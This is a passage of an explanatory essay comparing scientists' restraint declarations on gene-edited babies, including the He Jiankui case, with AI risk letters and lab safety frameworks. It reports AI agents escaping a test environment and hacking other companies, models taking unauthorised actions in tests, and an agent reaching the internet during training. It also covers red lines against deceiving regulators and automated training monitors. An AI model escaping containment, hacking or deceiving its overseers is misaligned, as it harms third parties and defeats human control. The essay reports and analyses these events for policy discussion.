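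Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make it easier to talk about severe risks and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. An opinion is common knowledge when people share it, know that the others share it, and know that the others know this too. Without it, a worried researcher who thinks everyone else is relaxed may well keep quiet.

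Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run three rival companies, all signed the sentence about extinction, but none of them had signed the pause letter. Their choice makes sense because an executive can call reducing the risk of extinction a global priority and still approve a larger training run, while approving one after signing the pause letter would have looked like breaking a promise.

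The extinction statement forbids nothing, but signing it still means accepting its premise. Meta's leaders did not sign it, according to the Center for AI Safety. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that Yann LeCun, who was then at Meta and had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, did not sign either.

### What the company employees agreed on

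*Pacing the Frontier* shows the same trade-off between breadth and content. It appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in case they are needed, but did not ask their employers to slow down.

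The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz admired the drafting of *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* because it asks for preparation to act, which is easier to support than action, uses "pacing", which sounds milder than "pause", and let people sign without agreeing on how bad the risks were. Mowshowitz thought any stronger wording would have reduced the number of signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction, objected that the phrase "emerging risks" lets the public think of security breaches while signatories think of the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was as ambiguous as possible "on purpose" but thought this was the right decision.

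In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) recorded 1,134 signatories on launch day: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from elsewhere. Of these, 267 were anonymous. By a rough count from that evening, which Mowshowitz reproduced the next day, just under 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter as companies. Their endorsements are unremarkable because the letter asks only the US government to act and requires no sacrifice from them.

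Seventy signatories added public comments, which help explain why people signed. Many had been surprised by the speed of progress and wanted a way to slow down before a crisis forced someone to improvise one. Several were thinking about their colleagues and rivals. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, expected coordination to become possible once people in China, the United States and the labs all saw that the others wanted to slow down too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, also signed to help establish this common knowledge, and hoped that labs would start designing mechanisms for slowing down without waiting for the government.

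Beyond that they wanted quite different things, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also observed:

- Leo Gao of OpenAI thought that survival required a coordinated slowdown.
- Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately.
- Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.
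- Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a badly designed attempt at pacing "could do more harm than good".
- Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced.

The 70 who commented chose to do so publicly, and most gave their names and employers, so the anonymous signatories may have had other reasons for signing. Still, if the US government proposed an actual slowdown, it could not count on every signatory's support.

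In their FAQ, the pause letter's organisers said they hoped that the labs would stop racing and coordinate, and that the proposal would "channel the political will" for slower reforms. They believed that the labs would privately welcome a pause that covered all of them. Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories saw it only when asked to sign, and not all of them agreed with every part. Some of the people listed had never signed. Pranksters added false names after the letter leaked, and ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported denials from supposed signatories. The number of signatures, now almost 32,000, is therefore a better measure of how many people were alarmed than of how many expected or wanted a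 pause of exactly six months.

### Red lines with and without content

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing, is the most specific of the nine texts. Its five red lines are that no AI system should:

- be able to make copies of itself, or make itself more capable, unless people explicitly approve and help;
- take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence";
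- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross any of the other four lines.

The other four lines depend on the one on deception, because a test can't detect dangerous abilities in a model that can reliably hide them. The scientists also said how governments could enforce the lines. Developers would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line. A country could sell AI abroad only if an international audit found that its rules met the common standard. Companies and public funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

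How these lines apply still depends largely on how their wording is interpreted. The agents that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 certainly did so without instructions, but whether they crossed the line on cyberattacks depends on how much damage counts as "serious". The line on self-improvement is also hard to apply. Nolan reported that Anthropic published research in June 2026 arguing that its Claude models were writing most of the code merged into its codebase. If an employee approves each change after a quick look, the company can argue that it has the human approval and assistance that the scientists required. According to the World Economic Forum (2025), a line against advice on weapons of mass destruction is similarly hard to apply, because the same answer may be useless to a beginner and decisive for a trained chemist.

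IDAIS has since turned to other questions. In Venice in September 2024, participants called for independent audits and research on verification, according to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). At the 2026 London meeting, participants urged states to cooperate against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reported their warning that, within a year, people with minimal technical skill would have some cyberattack abilities that only states have now. The London declaration puts more emphasis on what criminals and terrorists do with AI than on what AI does by itself.

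Unlike the Beijing statement, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* endorses no particular line. It gives examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions and banning systems that nobody can shut down, but leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This helped it attract more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations, including people who might have disagreed over any specific list. The signatories include two geneticists, Jennifer Doudna and George Church. Doudna had criticised the 2019 call for a moratorium on heritable genome editing, which was clear about what it would forbid.

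The Global Call asks governments to reach an agreement, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers suggest a treaty, national regulators with power to license and penalise, and an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. This deadline differs from the six months in the pause letter because nothing becomes permitted when it passes. It also makes failure easy to see, because anyone can check on 1 January 2027 whether such an agreement exists.

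### Do the declarations distract from present harms or serve the companies?

Critics of the pause letter and the extinction statement objected that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. The Future of Life Institute answered that it took those harms seriously too, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. The Center for AI Safety said that addressing present harms was crucial, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, argued that governments had to confront both kinds of risk.

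These replies show only that a person can care about both, which few critics would deny, and not that legislators and journalists have enough time for both. The extinction statement doesn't mention any harm that AI has already caused. The pause letter opens with propaganda and lost jobs as well as the loss of control, and it calls for liability for harm and ways to label AI-generated content. The Global Call includes mass surveillance and the safety of children among its examples, so the objection applies to it much less.

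Some also suspect that the companies benefit from these warnings. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it, and established firms may welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The signatures fit this suspicion quite well, because the heads of the leading labs signed the one-sentence statement, which forbade nothing, but not the call for a pause. They also fit the explanation many employees give, that no company can stop alone without losing ground to a less careful one. The signatures cannot show which explanation is right, but the companies' response to a rule that bound them all equally could.

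Some signatories of the July 2026 letter share the suspicion. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, who opposes regulatory capture (companies bending regulation to their own advantage), called his support "a bit of a conflicted endorsement". Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely, which does not promote Google. The objection is also weak against Hinton and Bengio, who have no frontier AI company to promote.

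### Expert disagreement and the two conditions for superintelligence

Experts disagree widely about the size of the risk. Many put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. In criticising *Pacing the Frontier*, Soares described a dispute between people who put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2% to 20% and people who put it at over 90%. Soares remarked that even the lowest of these figures would be intolerable for a bridge. The estimates still support different policies, because someone who puts the risk at 2% might accept careful testing, while someone who puts it at 90% would want to stop development.

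AI researchers agree much more readily on conditional statements. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98% thought labs should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93% thought labs should pause if they found "sufficiently dangerous" ones. The sample is small, and people with very different thresholds for "sufficiently" could give the same answer. Hadfield and Gao could both have agreed with the second statement, although only one of them thought it was time to slow down.

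This disagreement matters most for the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from left and right. The statement had more than 50,000 signatories early on and has since passed 134,000.

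The two conditions closely resemble those of the 2015 genome editing summit, which required the safety problems to be solved and society to reach consensus. Now, however, scientists have to reach consensus and the public only has to be strongly in favour. A large majority could provide "buy-in" even if a minority objected, so the public condition is easier to meet than it was in 2015. Buy-in still seems far off. Polling by the organisers found that 64% agreed with the statement and 5% favoured carrying on as now, according to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

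The scientific condition is harder to meet than its 2015 counterpart. Geneticists can edit embryos that will never be transferred to a womb and count the errors, but scientists can't examine a superintelligence before someone builds one, so they would have to agree on a prediction. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AI safety at Google, wrote in support of *Pacing the Frontier* that developers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. A company could also get around a ban on "development" by describing every training run before the last as work on something else.

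Sceptics such as LeCun weaken the extinction statement's claim that experts are worried. Under the superintelligence statement, disagreement among scientists helps keep the prohibition in place, because it stays as long as many of them doubt that superintelligence would be safe, however confident the rest are. Someone would have to decide how many doubters are enough to keep the prohibition, but the signatories did not name anyone to do this, just as the 2015 committee had not named anyone to measure societal consensus.

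## Whether scientists held back from making edited babies

No summit committee named anyone to decide whether its conditions had been met, so researchers had to judge that for their own work. He Jiankui, the Shenzhen biophysicist who created the first gene-edited babies, made that judgment himself and went ahead.

### What He Jiankui knew and what he cited

He Jiankui knew the prevailing view and repeated part of it in January 2017, at a small meeting in California that Jennifer Doudna had organised with William Hurlbut, a bioethicist at Stanford. Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019) recounts that he described his experiments on mice, monkeys and non-viable human embryos, and concluded that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". His conclusion closely matches the first condition of the 2015 summit statement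 but omits the second, broad societal consensus.

Five weeks later, on 7 March, He Jiankui applied to a Shenzhen hospital for ethical approval to edit embryos that would be used to start pregnancies. He wanted to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells, in the embryos of couples in which the man had the virus. In the application, he promised children who would resist HIV, smallpox and cholera. In June the first two couples heard the plan and volunteered, and six more joined later. The team washed the sperm to remove the virus, a reliable procedure, so the fathers' infections posed no danger to the embryos. He Jiankui's stated aim was to protect the children from catching HIV later in life, and from the stigma their parents had suffered.

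According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?*, the application to the hospital's reviewers also stated that the US National Academies had just approved embryo editing for serious disease "for the first time". The academies cannot approve experiments, and their February 2017 report had set ten criteria that any trial would have to meet.

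The table compares the experiment with all ten. The facts come from Science, the ethical analysis *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) and, for the children's health, The New York Times (2026).

| Criterion in the 2017 report | What He Jiankui did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No reasonable alternative | Used sperm washing, which already prevented infection from the father | No |
| Serious disease or condition | Chose a serious disease, but one the embryos did not have | Arguable |
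| Gene that causes the disease or strongly predisposes to it | Disabled a normal gene to add resistance | No |
| Change only to a common, healthy version | Gave neither twin the natural 32-letter deletion he was aiming for | No |
| Credible evidence on risks and benefits | Went ahead weeks after describing the safety problems as unsolved | No |
| Rigorous oversight | Evaded supervision, according to Chinese investigators | No |
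| Long-term follow-up | Says the children are healthy, but nobody independent has examined them | Unclear |
| Transparency | Told selected contacts and kept the trial from the public | No |
| Public participation | None | No |
| Safeguards against other uses | Looked for investors in "genetic medical tourism" | No |

The academies had admitted that some of their terms were vague, and He Jiankui could have argued that sperm washing was no alternative for a couple who feared stigma. But vagueness cannot excuse his failure to meet the other criteria in the table. CCR5 does not cause a disease on any reading of the terms, and no public discussion took place. The criteria were clear enough to rule out the experiment, but the academies had no power to enforce them, so it was up to the hospital to turn him down.

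It is uncertain whether the citation persuaded anyone at the hospital. Chinese investigators announced in January 2019 that He Jiankui had forged the ethical review papers, although according to *Science* they released no proof. If they were right, the hospital may not have held a genuine review for the citation to influence.

### How a list of conditions becomes permission

*The trust game* (Braun and Meacham, 2019) describes the 2017 report as a change from "forbidden until criteria are met" to "permitted if criteria are met". Both wordings rule out the work when the criteria aren't met, but a scientist who wants to go ahead can cite the second as permission and leave out the condition.

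The two forms also differ once someone believes that the conditions hold. "Not unless" makes the conditions necessary but leaves room for a refusal on other grounds, whereas "allowed if" makes them sufficient, so an applicant who claims to have met them seems entitled to approval. The 2017 committee was more careful, writing only that trials "might be permitted", but He Jiankui's application presented this as an approval that the academies had already given.

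He was not alone in reading the report as a positive decision. *Ethics assessment in research proposals adopting CRISPR technology*, a 2019 paper, says that the American academies gave the "go ahead" for altering human embryos, but adds that numerous conditions apply.

Stricter wording in the 2017 report would probably not have stopped him, however. The investigators found that he had begun assembling his team in June 2016, eight months before the report came out, so it cannot have given him the idea, though it did give him a respectable argument for the project. The 2015 statement was much less permissive and had been public for six months when he started, and it had not deterred him.

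The academies did not withdraw that argument after the births. The article on his ethics application, first published in MIT Technology Review, criticizes them for responding to the news by restating the 2017 conclusions he had used as his justification.

### What the people he told did

Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist who worked for He Jiankui, later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what he was doing before it became public. Their reactions, as Science reconstructed them, varied a good deal:

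- Hurlbut knew that he wanted to do the experiment and tried to dissuade him.
- Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford, says he discouraged the plan and then urged him to get proper ethical approval. When Quake heard in April 2018 that a woman was pregnant, he replied, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!"
- Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He Jiankui's DNA-sequencing company, warned him that he was "risking the health of the child you are editing", and asked not to be kept informed.
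- Bill Efcavitch, another adviser to the company, questioned the risk to his career and secretly hoped that the pregnancy would fail.
- Steve Lombardi, a business consultant, thought the technology too crude to use safely but spoke to potential investors anyway.
- Michael Deem, who had supervised his doctorate at Rice University in Texas, attended the first meeting at which couples considered whether to take part.

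None of the 60 people made the plan public. Some had objected as clearly as any summit committee, but they did so privately, so He Jiankui could ignore them without consequence.

In *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, Kofler (2019) reports that scientists who later spoke about their silence said they had felt uneasy but had been unsure what He Jiankui intended. That excuse is reasonable for someone who heard a vague ambition in 2016, but not for anyone who received the email about the pregnancy. Chen and colleagues suggest other reasons. Scientists normally treat such messages as confidential, a whistleblower risks a reputation as a troublemaker, and there was no obvious body to which an American could report an experiment in China.

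Chen and colleagues still hold those who kept silent partly responsible. They argue that professional codes require scientists to report serious misconduct even at some cost to themselves, and that earlier disclosure would almost certainly have ended the experiment sooner, because it ended as soon as the public learned of it. The second claim is less certain than they suggest. When the news broke, the website of the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, at first celebrated a "historical breakthrough" and deleted the article only after the worldwide outcry. A leak about a plan, with no babies yet to provoke outrage, might have met with denial or even approval. But it would have given the authorities and the hospital a chance to intervene, and a leak in 2017 would have come before either pregnancy.

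He Jiankui had intended to announce the births a month or two after the Hong Kong summit, together with a scientific paper. But the journalist Antonio Regalado of MIT Technology Review exposed the experiment first. He found a description of the trial in an official Chinese registry, where He Jiankui had posted it without telling Ferrell.

Other scientists quickly condemned He Jiankui. Braun and Meacham quote an open statement by 122 Chinese scientists, who called the experiment a major blow to Chinese science and unfair to honest colleagues. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* quotes Francis Collins, the NIH director, calling the experiment an "epic scientific misadventure". China's government ordered the team to stop work on 29 November, four days after the announcement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited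 babies experiment?* (2018). He Jiankui lost his university post, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sent him to prison.

The bioethicist Arthur Caplan agreed with the condemnation but did not think it was enough. Caplan (2019), in *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, recalls Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles who tried an early form of gene therapy on two patients in Israel and Italy after his own institution's review board had rejected the protocol. Cline defended himself by saying he knew of nobody else in the country with exactly his skills. A scientist who thinks this way will not give much weight to colleagues' opinions, and Caplan wanted penalties with "sufficient bite", including the loss of public funding. Cline did lose his federal funding, but only after he had treated the patients. Condemnation likewise came too late to affect He Jiankui's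 experiment and could only discourage the next person.

### Denis Rebrikov waited for the state

Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist who ran a genome-editing laboratory at a state fertility centre in Moscow, was the next person to announce such a plan. In June 2019, about seven months after the outcry over the twins, he told *Nature* that he was considering starting pregnancies with edited embryos. He too first proposed editing CCR5, but for women with HIV, who can infect a child during pregnancy or birth. He later proposed editing embryos for couples in which both partners were deaf because of mutations in a gene called GJB2.

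Rebrikov's second plan came closer to meeting the academies' criteria than He Jiankui's work had. If each parent has two faulty copies of GJB2, every embryo inherits deafness, so testing cannot find an unaffected one. Critics replied that preventing deafness did not justify the risk to a child, because deafness is not fatal and cochlear implants help many deaf children.

Rebrikov said he would not transfer an edited embryo without official approval. In October 2019 the Russian health ministry called the use of edited embryos premature and cited the World Health Organization's position. Rebrikov continued laboratory work on eggs, and no birth is known to have followed.

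The Russian government did more to stop Rebrikov than his peers did. He announced his plan after scientists around the world had denounced He Jiankui, and foreign critics did not persuade him to drop it. But the ministry took its reasoning from the WHO, which relied on a committee of scientists and ethicists, so expert opinion may have affected him through officials who could refuse permission. The scandal over He may also have led him to ask for permission first. In either case, a statement by scientists would have done little to restrain him if the government had been willing to approve his plan.

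### Laboratory research continued

Several laboratories have done the embryo research that every summit committee allowed. Junjiu Huang of Sun Yat-Sen University in Guangzhou led the first experiment, the 2015 attempt to repair the beta-thalassaemia gene. Leading Western journals rejected his paper, partly on ethical grounds, according to MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first* (2018).

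Some of this work made a clinical attempt look more dangerous. In 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University reported using CRISPR on embryos with one faulty copy of EYS, a gene in which mutations cause blindness. According to The New York Times, the repair failed in about half of the embryos, and some lost the entire chromosome that carries the gene. Egli told Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News he doubted that anyone would have tried CRISPR on an embryo in the clinic if these results had been known two years earlier.

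Egli's team then tried base editing, which nicks one strand of the DNA and changes a single letter, whereas CRISPR normally cuts both strands. They posted the results on 1 June 2026, in Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*. The team injected donated eggs, at fertilisation or just after it, with an editor aimed at PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, or at two genes for fetal haemoglobin, or at both targets. Some embryos received the editor as a finished protein and others as RNA, the instructions for making it. The researchers then separated many of the embryos into single cells, read the DNA of each, and compared them with embryos in which conventional CRISPR had cut the same sites. They found that:

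- Of 77 cells from 13 embryos that had received the protein, 61% had the intended change in both copies of PCSK9, 23% in one copy and 16% in neither.
- None of the 19 embryos that received RNA developed beyond the first few cell divisions, while 8 of 25 that received the protein reached the later stages before implantation.
- The two target chromosomes were intact in all 117 base-edited cells that the team checked. In 23 cells from the CRISPR embryos, it found 25 chromosome breaks at the target sites.
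- Seven of nine embryos were mosaics, meaning that their cells did not all carry the same edit.
- The editor aimed at the haemoglobin genes also changed DNA at 11 of 14 suspected wrong sites, one of them nearly as often as the intended target. The PCSK9 editor made almost no such errors.

Mosaicism makes it hard for a clinic to test an embryo reliably. Doctors remove a few cells from the outer layer, which forms the placenta, and in a mosaic embryo these cells may not match the ones that become the child.

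The Hastings Center's *Off Target* objected that publicity before peer review made the technology look safer than the evidence allowed. The objection proved justified. The preprint had reported no large deletions after base editing, but the version *Nature* published on 9 September reported some, though far fewer than with CRISPR, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*. Egli said nobody could currently use the technique safely in patients, and expected the study to discourage people from trying.

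Others expected the opposite. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at Berkeley, told The New York Times that the team was giving "baby improvers" a "how-to manual". Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, feared that the study might encourage wealthy people to try base editing on embryos, according to *人类胚胎首次实现精准基因编辑* (王, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper. Both expectations could turn out to be right, because the mosaics could deter a cautious doctor, while the finding that protein works better than RNA could encourage someone who wants to be first.

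Kathy Niakan's laboratory at Cambridge published its own base editing study in June 2026. The team switched off a gene called NANOG and found that embryos without it could not form the cells that later become the body. The University of Cambridge said that the British embryo regulator had licensed the work, that the team kept the embryos for at most six and a half days, and that British law prohibits using such embryos for a pregnancy.

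Both teams evidently know what the committees have asked for. According to Nature Asia (2026), Niakan's team wrote that clinical use would first need "broad societal debate and support". This is close to the 2015 condition that later committees had dropped. Jerabek and colleagues pointed out that neither of their edits would qualify for use in a pregnancy under the National Academies' latest recommendations, which allow only common, naturally occurring variants. Acknowledging these conditions was easy for both teams, since neither was trying to produce a child.

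### Restraint or lack of opportunity

Three children are known to have been born from edited embryos, all in He Jiankui's trial. Several laboratories can edit embryos, and Egli's team grew some to the stage when fertility clinics transfer them to a womb. Every known team except He's stopped before the transfer, as the summit committees had asked. If scientists freely ignored such requests, more edited babies would probably have been born by now.

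But most of these scientists had other reasons to stop, including technical risk. Egli's remark about his 2020 results suggests he thought data would deter people where a statement had not. Still, the risk did not deter He Jiankui, even though he had described the dangers himself.

The law was also an obstacle, certainly in Niakan's case. Demand was weak too, since most couples at risk can have their embryos tested instead. But Jerabek and colleagues note that many couples who test their embryos still do not have a baby, and that repairing affected embryos could give them more embryos to transfer. These couples would benefit from editing if it were safe, so doctors who refused to offer it would give up more than doctors do now.

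The number of births is also a poor measure of how many attempts were made. He Jiankui recruited eight couples, but only two pregnancies are known to have produced children. If both had failed, the trial might have left no public trace. It stayed secret for 17 months after the first couples volunteered, although dozens of outsiders knew about it or suspected it. It came to light because he had entered it in a registry. A clinic that wanted paying customers more than fame would have no reason to register its work. After the trial was exposed, American researchers and universities gave incomplete accounts of their dealings with him, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019).

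Counting scientific papers would not solve this problem, because researchers publish only the work they are willing to show. Surveys could reveal how many scientists disapprove of heritable editing, but not that any of them had given up a plan to do it. Better evidence would be a scientist who had the means and the wish to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo and dropped the idea because of a consensus statement. Rebrikov comes closest, but he was waiting for a ministry's approval.

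The statements therefore deserve some credit for specifying where laboratory work should stop, and researchers who depend on licences, employers and journals have stayed within that limit. There is much less evidence that peer disapproval can stop someone willing to work in secret.

Better technology would make the two explanations easier to tell apart. Egli's laboratory plans to look for ways to avoid mosaics and to test base editing on embryos of about 100 cells, the stage at which clinics usually freeze them. An embryo-screening company is supporting the work. If it succeeds, technical risk will explain less of doctors' restraint.

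## Whether AI developers held back

Unlike fertility doctors, AI companies have had no technical reason to avoid training larger models. If they held back after the researchers' declarations, they must have had some other reason.

### The six months after the pause letter

The pause letter called for six months without training any model more powerful than GPT-4, a period that would have ended around 22 September 2023. No leading lab announced that it would comply. Google went ahead most openly. In May its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a developers' conference that the company was already training a new model, Gemini, and in December Google announced that Gemini was ready. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training the largest Gemini model took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, compared with about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Google has not published the dates of the training run, but at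 least part of it very probably fell within the six months.

Two other releases from that period did not breach the letter. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023 and Meta released Llama 2 a week later, but by Epoch's estimates both took less computation than GPT-4. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. That was compatible with the letter, which Altman criticised as short on technical detail, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month earlier, so it was between large training runs and gave up little by waiting.

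Two prominent signatories had AI companies. Elon Musk had registered xAI about two weeks before the letter appeared, and the company released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. Emad Mostaque's company, Stability AI, released two small language models four weeks after the letter. Neither man broke the letter's terms, because these models were weaker than GPT-4. A pause on stronger models would have stopped their competitors while leaving Musk and Mostaque free to catch up. They may have been sincere, but their actions in 2023 don't show whether they were.

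Dario Amodei still thinks the labs were right to carry on. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying those models to investigating human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. But the letter had also asked the labs to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which did not require stronger models.

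### From warnings to company promises

Governments then asked companies to say in advance when they would stop. In October 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* proposed that developers set risk thresholds, commit to safeguards at each one and be prepared to pause if the safeguards were not in place.

Sixteen companies accepted much of this in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

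The companies had now made a promise about their own training runs, which few of them had done by signing researchers' declarations. But each chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that a promise to halt development when safeguards are not ready became common in the frameworks.

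The Seoul commitments cannot have caused the best-known frameworks, which predate them. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December (OpenAI, 2025), and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before Seoul. The commitments probably had more effect on Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which all published frameworks in the days before the Paris summit deadline. xAI produced only a draft in time and missed its own date for the final version by about three months.

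The frameworks are harder to trace back to the scientists' warnings. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed the extinction statement in May 2023, before their companies published any frameworks, so the statement could have influenced them. But the Seoul text does not cite the statement, and by then governments were asking for frameworks directly.

Two groups of researchers have scored the results:

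- Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared twelve frameworks with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%.
- Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined an earlier set of promises, which companies had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average across 16 companies was only a little over half.

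Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, while Wang and colleagues graded their visible actions. The two grades can differ because a company can keep to a vague framework without effort. Wang and colleagues could count only public evidence, so a company that protected its models well without disclosing it would have lost marks.

### How companies loosened their promises

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, has two main thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal group recommends what to do, and the company's leaders can reject its advice.

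In the same revision, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind had added a similar reservation two months earlier, writing that its use of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them. Anthropic had included one in a footnote in October 2024.

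These clauses make some sense. If a dangerous ability is already available to everyone, one company protects few people by withholding it. But the clauses also allow the least careful company to lower the standard for the rest, and a company that wants to relax its rules decides for itself whether the conditions hold.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise, made in 2023, to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that commitments by one company made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it was leading the race and its leaders thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

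Google had shown a year earlier how easily a company can take back a promise. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, which meant turning down military work it could have done. In February 2025 it deleted the passage on weapons. Hassabis and a colleague, James Manyika, explained that countries were now competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development.

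Google's weapons promise lasted more than six years, so it may well have influenced what the company built in that time. But Google needed nobody's permission to withdraw it and faced no penalty for doing so. Google DeepMind had also signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Its parent company's new principles did not cancel that pledge, but nobody can enforce it either.

### What stopped in 2026

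OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some work on at least two occasions in 2026.

| | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Break-in at Hugging Face; signs that the Astra model might reach "Critical" | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | That training, but not the largest planned run or many Astra workloads |
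| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised actions by its models during tests | Some training and other work | Not published | Most of it, under new safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | An agent reached the internet during training | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use, without live internet access |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to the company | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Start planned for January 2027 |

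Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, developers reward the model for completing tasks.

The events that led to the August pause began in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its frontier models from working in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access, then allowed each type of work again as it became safe enough. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's own framework required safeguards during development for a model at that level.

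The two-week pause covered only reinforcement learning on models intended for release. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, the largest planned run and a significant share of the work on Astra were still on hold, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had also started running automated monitors that used about a fifth as much computing power as the work they monitored. If the monitors raise an alarm, staff must now pause the run unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

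On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and set out the safeguards for releasing it. Astra is now on sale. The threshold therefore led OpenAI to delay its work and spend money on safeguards, but not to withhold the model from the public.

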